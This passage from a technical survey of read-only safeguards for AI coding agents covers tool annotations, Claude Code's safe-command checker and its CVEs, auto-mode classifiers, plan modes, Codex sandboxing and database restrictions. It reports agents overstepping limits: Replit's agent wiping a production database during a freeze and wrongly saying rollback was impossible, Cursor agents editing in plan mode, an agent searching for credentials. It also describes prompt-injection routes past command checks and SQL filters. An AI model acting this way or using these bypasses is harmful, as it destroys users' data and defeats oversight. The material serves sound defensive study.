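| WebMCP | Several separate yes-or-no hints | The website's developer | The read-only hint is false |

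The author of a tool knows its code best but may benefit from making it look safe. The company that deploys an agent bears the consequences of the agent's mistakes but may know little about the service behind a tool. A GPT's builder can be in either position. At the accounting firm, the builder might write the flags for a system that another company runs, based only on that company's OpenAPI description.

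Bedrock's setting avoids part of this problem because it only controls whether Bedrock asks for confirmation and doesn't describe what the tool does. If the accounting firm requires confirmation for `get_report`, Bedrock asks for it even if the tool's author says the report is harmless. The firm can still choose badly, such as by leaving confirmation off for a report tool that overwrites a spreadsheet.

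When a platform falls back on the HTTP method, the platform itself classifies the operation. It has less information about the service than either developer, but it can apply the rule to thousands of operations that nobody has labelled. WebMCP's default can cause unnecessary prompts for searches, while Bedrock's can let a write run without a prompt. The method rule can cause the first mistake when a service uses POST for searches, and the second when it uses GET for writes.

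### The case for richer labels

More categories would let a host handle each risk differently. After an invoice search, for example, it could keep running exchange-rate lookups but ask before any export. The commenter quoted in the Model Context Protocol post proposed three labels for this kind of rule: `reads_private_data`, `sees_untrusted_content` and `can_exfiltrate`. Microsoft's private-data and export categories resemble the first and third, and WebMCP's `untrustedContentHint` resembles the second.

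According to the same post, companies that adopt MCP want more annotations than it has, while developers of autonomous agents barely notice the existing ones. Companies often have rules that depend on the kind of data involved, and their software can't apply those rules from a single read-only flag alone.

The MCP maintainers' objection to labels that change no client's behaviour also applies to richer sets of labels. Developers still spend time filling in unused labels, and a company may wrongly believe that those labels protect it.

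WebMCP's newer hints mostly avoid this objection because agents can respond to them in specific ways. `consequentialHint` can trigger a prompt. For output marked with `untrustedContentHint`, Google Chrome recommends spotlighting. The agent's developer wraps the text in special markers or encodes it, and instructs the model to treat it as data. Chrome classes this defense as probabilistic because the model may still follow instructions planted in the text.

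Microsoft's categories are harder to justify as a way of controlling prompts, because the published prompt rules do not use them. A rule such as "ask before exporting after reading private data" would address this, since Copilot would need both categories to apply it. The WebMCP group took a similar approach in May, when it decided to determine what browsers would use a hint for before naming it.

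### Evidence on accuracy

The documentation from OpenAI, Microsoft, AWS and Google Chrome contains no measurements of how often developers set these flags correctly. Posts on OpenAI's forum are anecdotal, but they show why a builder might set a flag to `false`.

In *API permissions asked every time for GPT action*, the builder of a news GPT complains that ChatGPT asks for permission on every call, and another user recommends setting the flag to `false`. That advice is sensible if the GPT only fetches news. In *How to Disable Confirmation Requirement for External Service Calls in Custom GPT*, a builder reports that `false` worked on a POST request but doesn't say whether the request changed anything.

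The builder of a GPT named "Drifting Bottle Messenger" also set the flag to `false` on a POST operation, to "bypass the confirm button". According to *[BUG, Fixed] GPTs Actions POST API always failed*, the operation worked on the test page but failed in the published GPT until OpenAI fixed the problem. These builders wanted fewer interruptions for their users and weren't trying to mislead anyone. A builder whose operation sends messages or changes records has the same reason to choose `false`.

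Researchers could measure some of the method rule's errors from OpenAPI descriptions alone, by counting POST operations described as searches and GET operations described as sending or deleting something.

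## Claude Code's list of commands that run without asking

Through a single shell tool, which runs commands typed as text, an agent can list a folder, delete it or install software. A flag on the tool therefore cannot show whether a particular command only reads, so Claude Code checks the text of each command before running it. Anthropic wrote both the check and the list of harmless commands it uses, so here the host's maker, rather than the tool's author, declares an operation read-only.

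### Three tiers of approval

In its documentation of May 2026, Anthropic sorted the agent's actions into three tiers:

| Action | Does Claude Code ask first? | How long "don't ask again" lasts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading and searching files | No | Not applicable |
| Running a shell command | Yes, unless it is on the read-only list | Permanently, for that command in that project |
| Editing or creating a file | Yes | Until the session ends |

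The tiers describe Manual mode, in which the user answers the prompts. Since August 2026, new sessions on several plans have defaulted to auto mode, in which a language model reviews actions instead.

Claude Code reads files without asking only inside the working directory, which is the folder where the user started it plus any folders the user adds. The `permissions.blockReadsOutsideWorkingDirectories` setting makes the file tools block reads outside these folders instead of prompting the user. It also changes how Claude Code handles shell commands that read files there.

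Claude Code relies on the shell for searching more than the table suggests. On macOS and Linux, Anthropic leaves out its dedicated search tools by default, so the model searches with `grep` and `find`. Those searches run without a permission prompt only because both commands are on the read-only list.

### The commands on the list

According to Anthropic, the list includes commands that show or compare the contents of files (`cat`, `head`, `tail` and `diff`), search for text or files (`grep` and `find`), or report facts about files and folders (`ls`, `stat`, `du`, `wc` and `pwd`). It also includes `cd`, `echo`, `which` and the forms of `git` that only read. Users cannot edit the list, but they can write rules that make Claude Code ask before running a listed command or refuse to run it. They can also write rules that allow other commands.

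Git, the program most developers use to record versions of their files, is only partly on the list because some of its commands only read data while others change it. `git status`, which reports what has changed since the last saved version, runs without a prompt. `git commit`, which saves a new version, needs approval or a rule that allows it.

A user's rules about files don't cover every listed command. Suppose a bookkeeper forbids Claude Code to read `payroll.csv`. The rule blocks `cat payroll.csv`, because Claude Code recognises the command and the file name, but it doesn't block `grep -r unpaid .`, which searches every file in the current folder without naming any of them. If `payroll.csv` is in that folder, matching lines from it can still reach the model.

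### One command through the rules

Suppose the bookkeeper asks how many of September's invoices are unpaid, and the model proposes this line:

`cd exports && grep unpaid september.csv | wc -l`

In Manual mode, Claude Code handles it as follows:

1. It splits the line at the shell's operators. `&&` runs the next command if the previous one succeeded, and `|` passes one command's output to the next. The parts are `cd exports`, `grep unpaid september.csv` and `wc -l`.
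2. `cd exports` moves into a folder inside the working directory, which counts as read-only.
3. `grep` prints the lines that contain "unpaid". It is on the list, and nothing in this use of it calls for a further check.
4. `wc -l` counts those lines and is also on the list.
5. Every part qualifies, so the line runs without a prompt.

One unlisted part is enough to make Claude Code ask about the line, unless the user has a rule allowing that part. Small changes to a harmless command can have the same result:

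| Command | Why Claude Code asks |
| --- | --- |
| `grep unpaid exports/september.csv > unpaid.csv` | The `>` writes the result to a file, so the rules for editing files apply |
| `find exports -name september.csv -delete` | The last option deletes what the search finds |
| `find exports -name *.csv` | The shell replaces `*.csv` with matching file names, and a file name can look like an option |
| `cd exports && git status` | Running git in a new folder can execute that folder's hooks, which are scripts git starts by itself |
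| `cd exports && python count.py` | Python is not on the list, and a script can do anything |

If the user answers "don't ask again" to a compound command, Claude Code saves a separate rule for each part that needed approval, up to five. For example, after `git status && npm test` it saves a rule only for `npm test`, so approving the pair doesn't approve other commands that follow `git status`.

### Why the command's name is not enough

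The commands in that table begin with the names of programs people use to look things up, but the rest of the line turns the lookup into a write.

Options are the most direct way for a normally read-only command to do something else. `find` normally lists files, but it can also delete them, write its results to a file or start another program for each match. `sort` normally prints lines in order, but has an option that saves them to a file. A rule that approved every command starting with `find` would also approve deletions, so Claude Code does not let a user's general rule for `find` cover those actions. The user has to approve the exact command.

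Redirection can overwrite a file even when the program being run only reads. For example, `cat` doesn't need write access to copy one file over another, because the shell opens the target file and sends `cat`'s output there.

A shell command can have another command nested inside it. In `echo "$(git clean -f)"`, the shell first runs the inner command, which deletes files that git isn't tracking, and then `echo` prints the result. Claude Code applies a user's ask and deny rules to nested commands as well as to the outer one.

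A command's name doesn't always show what will run. Programs such as `timeout` and `nice` run another command given to them, so Claude Code ignores a fixed set of these wrappers and checks the command inside. It doesn't do this for `npx` or `docker exec`, which also run whatever follows them. A user who allows everything that starts with `devbox run`, a similar launcher, has also allowed `devbox run rm -rf .`, which deletes the current folder. Users can also define an alias or function with the same name as a standard program. On 30 October 2026, Anthropic changed Claude Code's shell to clear any alias or function named `which`, so that the listed command runs the system's own version.

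Some commands can expose credentials without writing anything. On Windows, looking up a file on a network share can send the user's login credentials to the machine hosting it, so Claude Code asks before running an otherwise read-only command if its arguments include a network path. It also asks before running `ps`, which lists running programs, if the options could make it print their environment variables, which often contain passwords.

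The checker has to split and interpret the command line exactly as the shell will. If it treats text as an argument when the shell treats it as a command, the shell will run a command that the checker didn't evaluate. Matching the shell is difficult because the shell expands variables and file patterns, and applies its quoting rules, before any program starts. These rules also differ between shells, and programs read their options differently.

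Claude Code asks the user for approval when it cannot fully parse a command line. It always asks about commands longer than 10,000 characters, which exceed what its analysis can handle. This is the fail-safe default that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended, but it doesn't catch parsing errors that the checker fails to detect, because those produce no prompt.

### Security advisories in 2025 and 2026

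Researchers have repeatedly found such errors. Public vulnerability databases give each flaw a CVE number and usually a severity score from 0 to 10 under a system called CVSS. CVSS versions 3 and 4 calculate scores differently, so the table gives the version in brackets.

| Flaw | Published | Severity | Fixed in | What failed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CVE-2025-54795 | 4 August 2025 | 9.8 (v3.1) | 1.0.20 | Command parsing |
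| CVE-2025-55284 | 15 August 2025 | 7.1 (v4.0) | 1.0.4 | The list of safe commands was too broad |
| CVE-2025-58764 | 10 September 2025 | 8.7 (v4.0) | 1.0.105 | Command parsing |
| CVE-2025-64755 | 20 November 2025 | 8.7 (v4.0) | 2.0.31 | Read-only validation |
| CVE-2025-66032 | 3 December 2025 | 8.8 (v3.1) | 1.0.93 | Read-only validation |
| CVE-2026-24887 | 3 February 2026 | 7.7 (v4.0) | 2.0.72 | Command parsing |
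| CVE-2026-24053 | 3 February 2026 | 6.5 (v3) | 2.0.74 | Syntax particular to one shell |
| CVE-2026-25722 | 6 February 2026 | 7.7 (v4.0) | 2.0.57 | Directory changes combined with writes |
| CVE-2026-25723 | 6 February 2026 | 7.7 (v4.0) | 2.0.55 | Validation of piped commands |

The parsing error in GitLab's *CVE-2025-54795* (2025) has the highest score and let an untrusted command run without the confirmation prompt. OSV's *GHSA-qxfv-fcpc-w36x* (2025), the entry for CVE-2025-58764 in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, describes another parsing error with the same result. The flaw in GitLab's *CVE-2025-66032* (2025) let an attacker bypass the read-only check and run arbitrary code.

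GitLab's scores of 9.8 and 8.8 differ only in that the lower one assumes a user has to take some action first. In both, the effect on the secrecy, integrity and availability of the user's data has the highest possible rating.

According to NVD's *CVE-2025-55284 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, Claude Code's list of safe commands was broad enough to let someone read a file and send its contents over the network without confirmation. The severity score reflects a high loss of confidentiality and no loss of integrity. Nothing on the user's machine had to change, so a checker that looked only for writes to local files could have missed the leak even if it worked as designed. A list of commands that run without asking therefore has to exclude programs that can send data over the network, as well as those that write files.

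To exploit these four flaws reliably, an attacker had to get untrusted text into the model's context, as in any prompt injection. The checker then had to misjudge the command that the text led the model to propose. The first condition is fairly easy to meet with a coding agent, because its work is largely reading files that other people wrote. OSV's *GHSA-7mv8-j34q-vp7q* (2025) states no such condition for CVE-2025-64755, which allowed writes to arbitrary files on the user's machine.

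The 2026 advisories describe similar flaws. OSV's *GHSA-qgqw-h4xq-7w8w* (2026) concerns `find`, one of the commands on the read-only list. The other three flaws allowed writes to places that Claude Code was meant to protect. OSV's *GHSA-66q4-vfjg-2qhh* (2026) describes changes to protected folders, including the one that holds Claude Code's own settings. The flaw in Shodan's *Vulnerability Details CVE-2026-24053* affected only people who used zsh, a common alternative to the bash shell. The flaw in NVD's *CVE-2026-25723 Detail* (2026) affected only sessions in which the user had turned on automatic acceptance of edits.

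Publication dates are a poor guide to when the errors existed. Anthropic fixed CVE-2025-66032 in version 1.0.93 and had released the later version 1.0.105 by 10 September 2025. The public learned of the flaw in December, at least twelve weeks after the fix. Claude Code normally updates itself, so most users would have had the corrected version by then.

The stack.watch tracker page *Anthropic Claude Code* lists 17 vulnerabilities from the start of 2026 to mid-May. Those about command validation all date from February, and later entries concern other parts of the product, such as the dialog for trusting a folder. *Anthropics claude-code Vulnerabilities*, from the tracking service RadicalNotion.AI, lists 34 since 2025. None of the 34 is in the US government's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used, although three have public exploit code. Their absence from the catalogue is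 mild reassurance at best, since the leak of a file from a developer's laptop may go unnoticed.

### How the check has changed

Anthropic has loosened the check in some places and tightened it in others. In April 2026, Claude Code stopped prompting for read-only commands with file patterns, such as `ls *.ts`, and for commands that first move into the project folder. In May, it still prompted for any line that combined `cd` with `git`. By the end of October, it prompted for such lines only if the `cd` led to a different folder, since moving to the current folder doesn't expose git to new hooks.

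The tighter rules mostly concern unusual ways of writing a command. Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.246 Major Updates* (2026) reports that since late August, Claude Code has always asked before running a line that ends in `&&` or `||` with nothing after it. Later versions began to check the files that a command reads through input redirection and the files written by `tee`, which copies its input to a file.

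The same August release warns users about rules that allow too much, such as `Bash(git * main)`. The asterisk matches any text, including an option that makes git run an arbitrary program. Anthropic's own documentation had included this rule in a sample configuration in May, which suggests that even the people who build the checker can easily misjudge a pattern.

On 6 November, Anthropic changed how Claude Code handles `which`, a command that reports where a program is stored. Claude Code now asks before running `which` with any option outside a set used for looking up and displaying programs, so an unforeseen option triggers a prompt. For `find`, the documentation instead lists the actions that trigger a prompt.

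Misclassification can also make the session transcript misleading. Releasebot's *Claude Code Updates & Release Notes* records a fix for commands that deleted or overwrote files but appeared in the transcript as searches or reads. Anyone skimming the transcript for changes would have missed them.

### The case for fewer prompts

The argument against making Claude Code ask about every command, despite these failures, is that people stop reading the prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of them. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the figure at 97%. By contrast, users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval.

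The acceptance rate alone doesn't prove that users are inattentive, because most proposed commands are probably safe and a careful reviewer would accept those too. The comparison with plans is also imprecise, because a user may reject a harmless plan for taking the wrong approach.

Better evidence comes from a controlled study in which Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work without saying which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

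The testers may have been less careful than they would be with their own files, since they were working in an environment built for the study. That explains the decline over a session less well, and the decline is directly relevant to the read-only list. If every `ls` and `grep` produced a prompt, users would reach their fiftieth prompt much sooner and pay less attention when asked to approve a deletion.

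Users who tire of prompts also remove them by much cruder means than Anthropic's list. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written their own rule allowing some shell commands. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a script can delete or send anything. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts switched off. A list that occasionally approves a command it shouldn't may therefore be safer than a stricter one that leads people to write such broad rules.

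### Review by a model

Auto mode replaces most prompts with a classifier, a language model that decides whether to block an action. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced it as a preview in March. On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on Pro, Max and Team plans, unless the user or an administrator had chosen another mode. File reads and searches made with the built-in tools still run without review, as do edits inside the project. Shell commands go to the classifier, and even those on the read-only list may have to wait for its decision. In this mode, Claude Code also ignores users' rules that allow whole interpreters, since these would let scripts run without review.

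The classifier checks whether an action is harmful and whether the user authorised it, not whether it is read-only. In one of Anthropic's examples, an agent met a login error and began searching configuration files for other credentials. Every step of that search could be a `grep` command, which the read-only list would allow to run without asking. The classifier is meant to block the search because the user never offered those credentials.

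In the study with paid testers, the classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), including 800 that the tester had approved. Testers stopped only six of the commands it allowed, so neither would have caught the remaining 110. The classifier did worse on an earlier set of 52 actions from real sessions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. It let 17% of those through (about nine actions), usually because it detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees.

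Anthropic says auto mode is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems. It compares the classifier with people who approve prompts without reading them, and someone who reads each prompt may do better than the classifier. A bookkeeper who can't tell a safe `find` command from a dangerous one probably gains more from the classifier than a database administrator.

Codex's reviewing agent, Auto-review, does a similar job. Trajectory Labs, a testing company that Anthropic commissioned, ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each against both products. No attacks succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review. In Codex's full-access mode, the rate was 19.03%.

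The difference between Codex's two modes suggests that its reviewer stops many attacks. The difference between the products is much weaker evidence about their reviewers. Only 0.09% of the attacks on average succeeded against Claude models with permission prompts switched off and no extra safeguards, so most of the gap comes from how often each model followed the planted instructions in the first place. The attacks used a browser connection built for the test, and OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

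## Read-only modes in coding agents

Claude Code's list of safe commands applies to one command at a time. Coding agents also offer modes meant to keep a whole session read-only, so that a user can ask about a project or agree on a plan before the agent changes anything. Developers can build such a mode by telling the model not to write, removing or blocking the tools that write, or using the operating system to block writes.

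### Replit's code freeze

In a well-known failure in July 2025, the only safeguard was an instruction to the model. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with the agent of Replit, a company that hosts its customers' code and databases. He declared a code freeze, meaning that the agent should change nothing without his permission. By his account on X, the agent then ran a command that wiped the production database, which held live data on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. The agent also told him that a rollback could not restore the data, but he tried one and it worked.

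Lemkin had typed the freeze into the chat, but the agent kept the same tools and database access. He complained afterwards that Replit gave users no way to enforce a freeze. The model produced the agent's explanation, that it had panicked, after the event, so it is poor evidence of why the agent ran the command.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and offered Lemkin a refund and an investigation. He said Replit was starting to separate development databases from production databases automatically, and that its agent would have to search Replit's documentation. The company was also working on staging environments, where users can test changes before release, and on a planning and chat mode that would not change the code. Users could already restore a project from a backup with one click.

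Separating the development and production databases does the most to prevent a repeat, because a command run during development then reaches only the development database, even if the model doesn't follow the user's instructions. Searching the documentation only changes the information available to the model, and the value of a planning mode depends on what enforces it.

### Claude Code's plan mode

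Claude Code's plan mode has relied on instructions and enforcement to varying degrees. *What Actually Is Claude Code's Plan Mode?* (2025), a blog post by the programmer Armin Ronacher, describes the mode as of December 2025. Entering it added a prompt that forbade the model to edit anything except its plan file or to run tools that weren't read-only. Claude Code repeatedly reminded the model of these rules during the session. The editing tools stayed available, and the model seemed to use one of them to write the plan. Ronacher found no enforcement beyond the prompt, though he had expected the tools to become read-only.

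Anthropic now says that in plan mode, Claude Code blocks edits until the user approves the plan. Users can write scripts called hooks, which normally can approve or refuse tool calls automatically, but in plan mode a hook's approval has no effect on edits or any other call that isn't read-only.

The one large exception to the block is a terminal session where the user could switch to `bypassPermissions`, the mode that skips nearly all prompts. Starting Claude Code with `--allow-dangerously-skip-permissions` lifts the block even though it only makes that mode available and doesn't turn it on. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* adds that such a session can even write to protected folders during planning without a prompt. Unless the user has written a rule against edits, only the instruction then keeps the model from editing. Ronacher usually runs Claude Code with all permissions granted,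 so he may have been looking at this exception. Such sessions are unlikely to be rare, because many users start Claude Code with permission prompts switched off.

Shell commands follow different rules from edits. Commands on the read-only list generally run without a prompt. For other commands, the session's settings determine who decides:

- If auto mode is available, its classifier reviews the command by default.
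- If it isn't, Claude Code asks the user.
- If the user could switch to `bypassPermissions`, neither the classifier nor the user reviews it, apart from a few commands that still prompt.

The classifier checks for harmful or unauthorised actions, so it can approve a command that writes. In versions 2.1.212 to 2.1.217, Claude Code prompted the user about every command outside the list unless bypass permissions were available.

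### Cursor's Ask and Plan modes

The code editor Cursor has one mode for questions and another for plans. Its help page *Ask mode* describes a read-only mode in which the agent explores code without editing it, but does not explain how Cursor prevents edits. Users' accounts suggest that Cursor blocks the editing tools. In *Agent doesn’t know it lacks Edit access*, a bug report from July 2025, a user complains that the model does not detect that Ask mode has withheld its editing tool, so it tries to edit files and sometimes fails to answer the question.

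In *SDK*, Lade asks Cursor to add Ask mode to its software development kit, because models can ignore a prompt that forbids writing. Lade says the editor's version blocks edits and shell commands that make changes. Cursor replied that its modes were "a little bit in flux", without confirming or correcting this description. Ask mode probably belongs with the modes that block tools, but the evidence comes from users.

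Posit, which makes data analysis software, says that its assistant's Ask mode refuses to edit files, run R or Python code, use any MCP tools, or run any shell command not known to be read-only. The assistant doesn't prompt the user to approve a refused action, and the setting that skips approvals doesn't lift these restrictions.

Cursor's Plan mode has a worse record. In *Plan mode allows editing files still*, Cursor's staff confirmed that the agent was editing files before the user approved a plan. They called this "a bug on our side with model-specific behavior" and recommended switching from Gemini 3 Pro to Claude 4.5 Sonnet or GPT-5. In *Composer 1 agent edits files in Plan Mode instead of only proposing*, a user posted a screenshot of four edited files. The user had seen the problem only with Cursor's Composer 1 model, and thought the prompt was enough to make other models only propose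 changes.

In *Cursor edited a file while in plan mode*, Carlos reported another case with Claude 4.6 Opus in a March 2026 version of Cursor. Cursor's staff replied that this was a known issue and suggested starting a fresh chat, where the restriction was more reliable, and using phrases such as "update the plan to include X".

The advice suggests that Plan mode relied at least partly on instructions to the model, because a check in the host would not depend on the choice of model, the length of the conversation or the user's phrasing. Forum posts cannot be used to estimate how often Plan mode failed.

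Cursor's Plan mode has also blocked edits it should have allowed. In *Plan mode no longer updates plan files*, which concerns version 2.6.13, Cursor's staff acknowledged that the mode was blocking all edits, including those to the plan itself. A planning mode that saves its plan as a file has to allow edits to that file and block all others.

### Codex CLI's read-only sandbox

OpenAI's Codex CLI can run commands in a read-only sandbox enforced by the operating system. The kernel, the core of the operating system that programs need to open files and network connections, blocks any attempt to change a file. OpenAI's *Sandbox* explains that the limits also apply to the programs Codex starts, such as git, package managers and test runners.

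On macOS, OpenAI's Codex runs commands in Seatbelt, a sandbox framework built into the system. Codex starts them through `sandbox-exec` with a policy that matches the chosen mode, and the kernel checks their operations against that policy.

On Linux, Codex uses a tool called bubblewrap, or `bwrap`, together with a kernel feature called seccomp. According to OpenAI's *codex-linux-sandbox*, the default setup works roughly as follows:

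1. Codex looks for an installed copy of `bwrap` outside the current folder. If it finds none, it uses a copy supplied with Codex.
2. Bubblewrap gives the command its own namespaces, which are separate views of the system's user accounts and running processes.
3. It mounts the whole filesystem read-only. In the more permissive `workspace-write` mode, it then makes chosen folders writable again.
4. If the network is off, it also puts the command in a separate network namespace, cut off from the machine's ordinary connections.
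5. Codex's helper program sets a flag that stops the command from gaining extra privileges, and adds a seccomp filter that restricts network-related requests to the kernel.
6. The command starts. If it tries to create, change or delete an ordinary file, the kernel returns an error.

A child process inherits its parent's view of the disk, its seccomp filter and the ban on extra privileges. If a test script starts Python and Python starts another program, that program can't write to the disk either. Unlike Claude Code's command checker, the sandbox doesn't have to interpret the command line. It blocks `find -delete`, a redirection with `>` and a script that overwrites a spreadsheet in the same way.

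Users can also test this barrier without a model by using the `codex sandbox` command to run a program they choose under a permission profile. On macOS, the command can log what the sandbox denied. OpenAI's *Permissions* says that on macOS, Codex refuses to run a command if the system can't enforce the selected policy. On Windows, the fallback sandbox has weaker network isolation, and Codex refuses policies it can't support.

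### What the sandbox still permits

Codex's older `read-only` setting lets commands read any file that the user's account can read. That usually includes files outside the project folder where Codex was started, such as a payroll folder elsewhere on the disk or the keys used to log in to other machines.

OpenAI's newer permission profiles, which are in beta, can also block reads. For example, a profile can forbid reading any file whose name ends in `.env`, where programmers often keep passwords. However, Codex normally ignores the new profile, including its bans on reading, if any configuration file it loads contains the older `sandbox_mode` setting.

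Codex turns off network access for commands by default, so a script that finds a password can't send it to an outside server. Anthropic argues that a sandbox needs to limit both file and network access, because an agent could otherwise leak login keys over the network, or use unrestricted file access to escape the sandbox and gain network access.

OpenAI's documentation includes an example profile that makes files read-only but allows access to one approved internet address. If that address belonged to an accounting system, a sandboxed command could send a request to delete an invoice. The read-only restriction would not block it, because nothing on the local disk would change.

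Codex's own web search works even when commands have no network access. By default, it returns results from an index that OpenAI maintains instead of fetching live pages. This reduces exposure to planted instructions, but OpenAI still tells users to treat the results as untrusted.

Codex's sandbox covers only commands on the user's machine. MCP servers, app connectors and browser tools have separate controls. If Codex calls the falsely labelled `get_report` on a remote accounting server, that server can still overwrite the bookkeeper's spreadsheet, so a user who selects read-only mode still depends on the rules for MCP calls.

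### Approvals are a separate setting

Codex's sandbox determines what a command can do, and its approval policy determines when Codex asks to go further. The user sets them independently:

| Sandbox | Approval policy | If the agent needs to change a project file |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `read-only` | `on-request` | Codex asks the user |
| `read-only` | `never` | The change fails |
| `workspace-write` | `on-request` | The change succeeds |
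| `danger-full-access` | `never` | The change succeeds, as it would anywhere on the machine |

With the read-only sandbox, `never` is the strictest approval policy because nobody can approve an exception, though the name can sound permissive. OpenAI recommends this combination for automated jobs, where no one is present to answer prompts. Combining `never` with `danger-full-access` removes both the sandbox and the prompts.

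Under `on-request`, the agent needs approval to go beyond read-only access, and that approval can come from another model. If the user turns on Auto-review, a reviewing agent decides on eligible requests to leave the sandbox. OpenAI lets it approve low-risk and medium-risk actions when its policy permits them, but high-risk actions need sufficient authorisation from the user. If the review fails or times out, the action doesn't run.

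### A test that writes a cache file

Suppose a programmer wants to know why an invoice total is wrong. The agent proposes `npm test`, which runs the project's tests. The test program reads the code and reports two failures. The programmer wants only this report, but the program also saves the names of the failed tests in a cache file in the project folder, so that it can run them first next time.

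If read-only mode is enforced only by an instruction, the model may well treat running tests as reading, since the purpose is to find something out. The test program would still write its cache to disk.

In Ask mode, Posit's assistant would refuse to run `npm test` because the command is not known to be read-only. The folder would stay unchanged, but the programmer wouldn't learn which tests fail. If the mode blocked only the editing tool, the test program could still save a file, because it would run in a shell with normal permissions.

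In Claude Code's plan mode, once the classifier or the user approves the command, it runs with whatever write access the session allows. The prompt shows `npm test`, from which the programmer can't tell that the command may write a cache file.

In Codex's read-only sandbox, the test program can read the code, but the kernel stops it from creating the cache. Some test programs print a warning and still report the two failures, while others stop with an error, which the model may mistake for a fault in the invoice software. If the approval policy is `on-request` and the programmer agrees to run the tests outside the sandbox, the program creates the cache.

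| Design | Do the tests run? | Is the cache file saved? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction only | If the model considers them a read | Yes, if they run |
| Posit's Ask mode | No | No |
| Claude Code's plan mode | If the classifier or user approves | Yes, if the session allows the write |
| Codex's read-only sandbox, `never` | They start, but may stop when a write fails | No |

### Two controls in Claude Code

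Claude Code also has an operating-system sandbox, but it is off by default. The sandbox covers shell commands and the processes they start, but not the built-in Read, Edit and Write tools, which follow the permission rules. The University of Vermont warns that the most common mistake is assuming the sandbox restricts everything Claude reads.

A bookkeeper who wants to keep the agent away from `payroll.csv` could forbid it in the permission rules, in the sandbox or in both. The results differ:

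| Protection for `payroll.csv` | Built-in Read tool | `cat payroll.csv` | A Python script that opens the file |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Permission rule, sandbox off | Blocked | Blocked | Can read it |
| Sandbox restriction only | Can read it | Blocked | Blocked |
| Permission rule, sandbox on | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

The permission rule catches `cat` by the file name in the command, but it can't detect which files a Python script will open. The sandbox catches the script when it tries to open the file, but doesn't affect a tool that runs outside it. When the sandbox is on, Claude Code adds the paths from the permission rules to the sandbox's restrictions, so a single rule covers all three routes.

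As with reads, the sandbox does not cover writes made by the built-in editing tool, so a bookkeeper who uses the sandbox to protect the exports folder also needs a permission rule against that tool. MCP servers and hooks also run outside the sandbox. Anthropic describes ways to restrict them together with the file tools by running the whole Claude Code process inside a boundary such as a container or a virtual machine.

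Permission rules and the sandbox also differ in who can weaken them. An organisation can set a permission rule that its users can't override. In the sandbox, a setting that allows reading a path takes precedence over one that forbids it, so, according to the University of Vermont, users can widen their own access.

When the sandbox is on, Claude Code normally runs sandboxed commands without a prompt, but in plan mode it reviews them as it would without a sandbox. Confining a command to the project folder limits the damage it can do, but the command may still change files there.

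### Why users widen the sandbox

A strict read-only sandbox interferes with builds, which write compiled files, with many tests, which create temporary files, and with package managers, which download software. This gives programmers a practical reason to loosen it. When it starts, Codex recommends read-only mode for folders without version control and `workspace-write` for folders with it. The `workspace-write` mode lets Codex change files in the project and in temporary folders.

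Even in this wider mode, Codex keeps the `.git` folder read-only, so a routine `git commit` fails inside the sandbox. Changes the agent is allowed to make can outlast the session, and OpenAI warns that a user or another tool may later run an edited script outside the sandbox. For example, an agent with no network access could change a build script that gains network access when the programmer later runs it.

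The sandbox sometimes fails to start. After Codex 0.115.0 switched to its own copy of bubblewrap, OpenAI received reports of this on Ubuntu Linux. Ubuntu's security settings let the system's copy of bubblewrap create the namespaces it needed but blocked other copies from doing so. OpenAI changed Codex to prefer the system's copy. For systems where the problem persists, OpenAI gives a command that turns off the restriction, which loosens a protection for other programs as well.

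Users can loosen the sandbox gradually by making one more folder writable or writing a rule that lets a particular command run outside it. The quickest fix for a failing build is `danger-full-access`, which removes every limit. OpenAI recommends this setting inside a container that supplies its own isolation, but it also works on an ordinary laptop.

None of this evidence shows how many users turn off a sandbox. The closest figure is about permission prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have used `bypassPermissions` or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command. Choosing "don't ask again" may cover only one harmless command, so the figure overstates how many users have given up oversight.

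Users may also avoid a read-only mode because it blocks tools they need. In *"brake" toggle to prevent agent from making changes*, a Cursor user asked for a switch that would stop the agent from editing. Staff recommended Ask mode, but the user had found its search tool too weak to look through log files and generated code, so they stayed in Agent mode, which can edit files, and began about one prompt in ten with "DO NOT CHANGE ANY CODE".

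## Read-only access to databases

A sandbox on the user's machine cannot protect records on a database server, but the server itself can reject writes. In PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, for example, some methods of blocking writes are much stronger than others.

Suppose the accounting system stores its invoices in PostgreSQL, and the firm gives its agent a tool that accepts any SQL query. The firm could try to keep the tool read-only in four ways:

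| Restriction | What enforces it | Can the connected session switch it off? | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A filter that accepts only queries beginning with `SELECT` | The MCP server's code | No, but a query can often get around it | Functions that write, and further statements in the same text |
| A read-only transaction | PostgreSQL, until the transaction ends | Yes, by ending the transaction | Temporary tables and some writes to disk |
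| A session default of read-only transactions | PostgreSQL, at the start of each transaction | Yes, by changing a setting | The same as a read-only transaction |
| A role granted only `SELECT` | PostgreSQL, at every statement | No, unless it also has access to a stronger role | Functions that act with their owner's rights, and temporary tables |

### Filters that look for SELECT

A filter checks a query's text before PostgreSQL receives it. OSV's *CVE-2025-59333* describes an MCP database server whose read-only mode checked whether the text started with `SELECT`. The software that passed queries to PostgreSQL accepted several statements at once, so a harmless `SELECT` followed by a deletion could pass the check.

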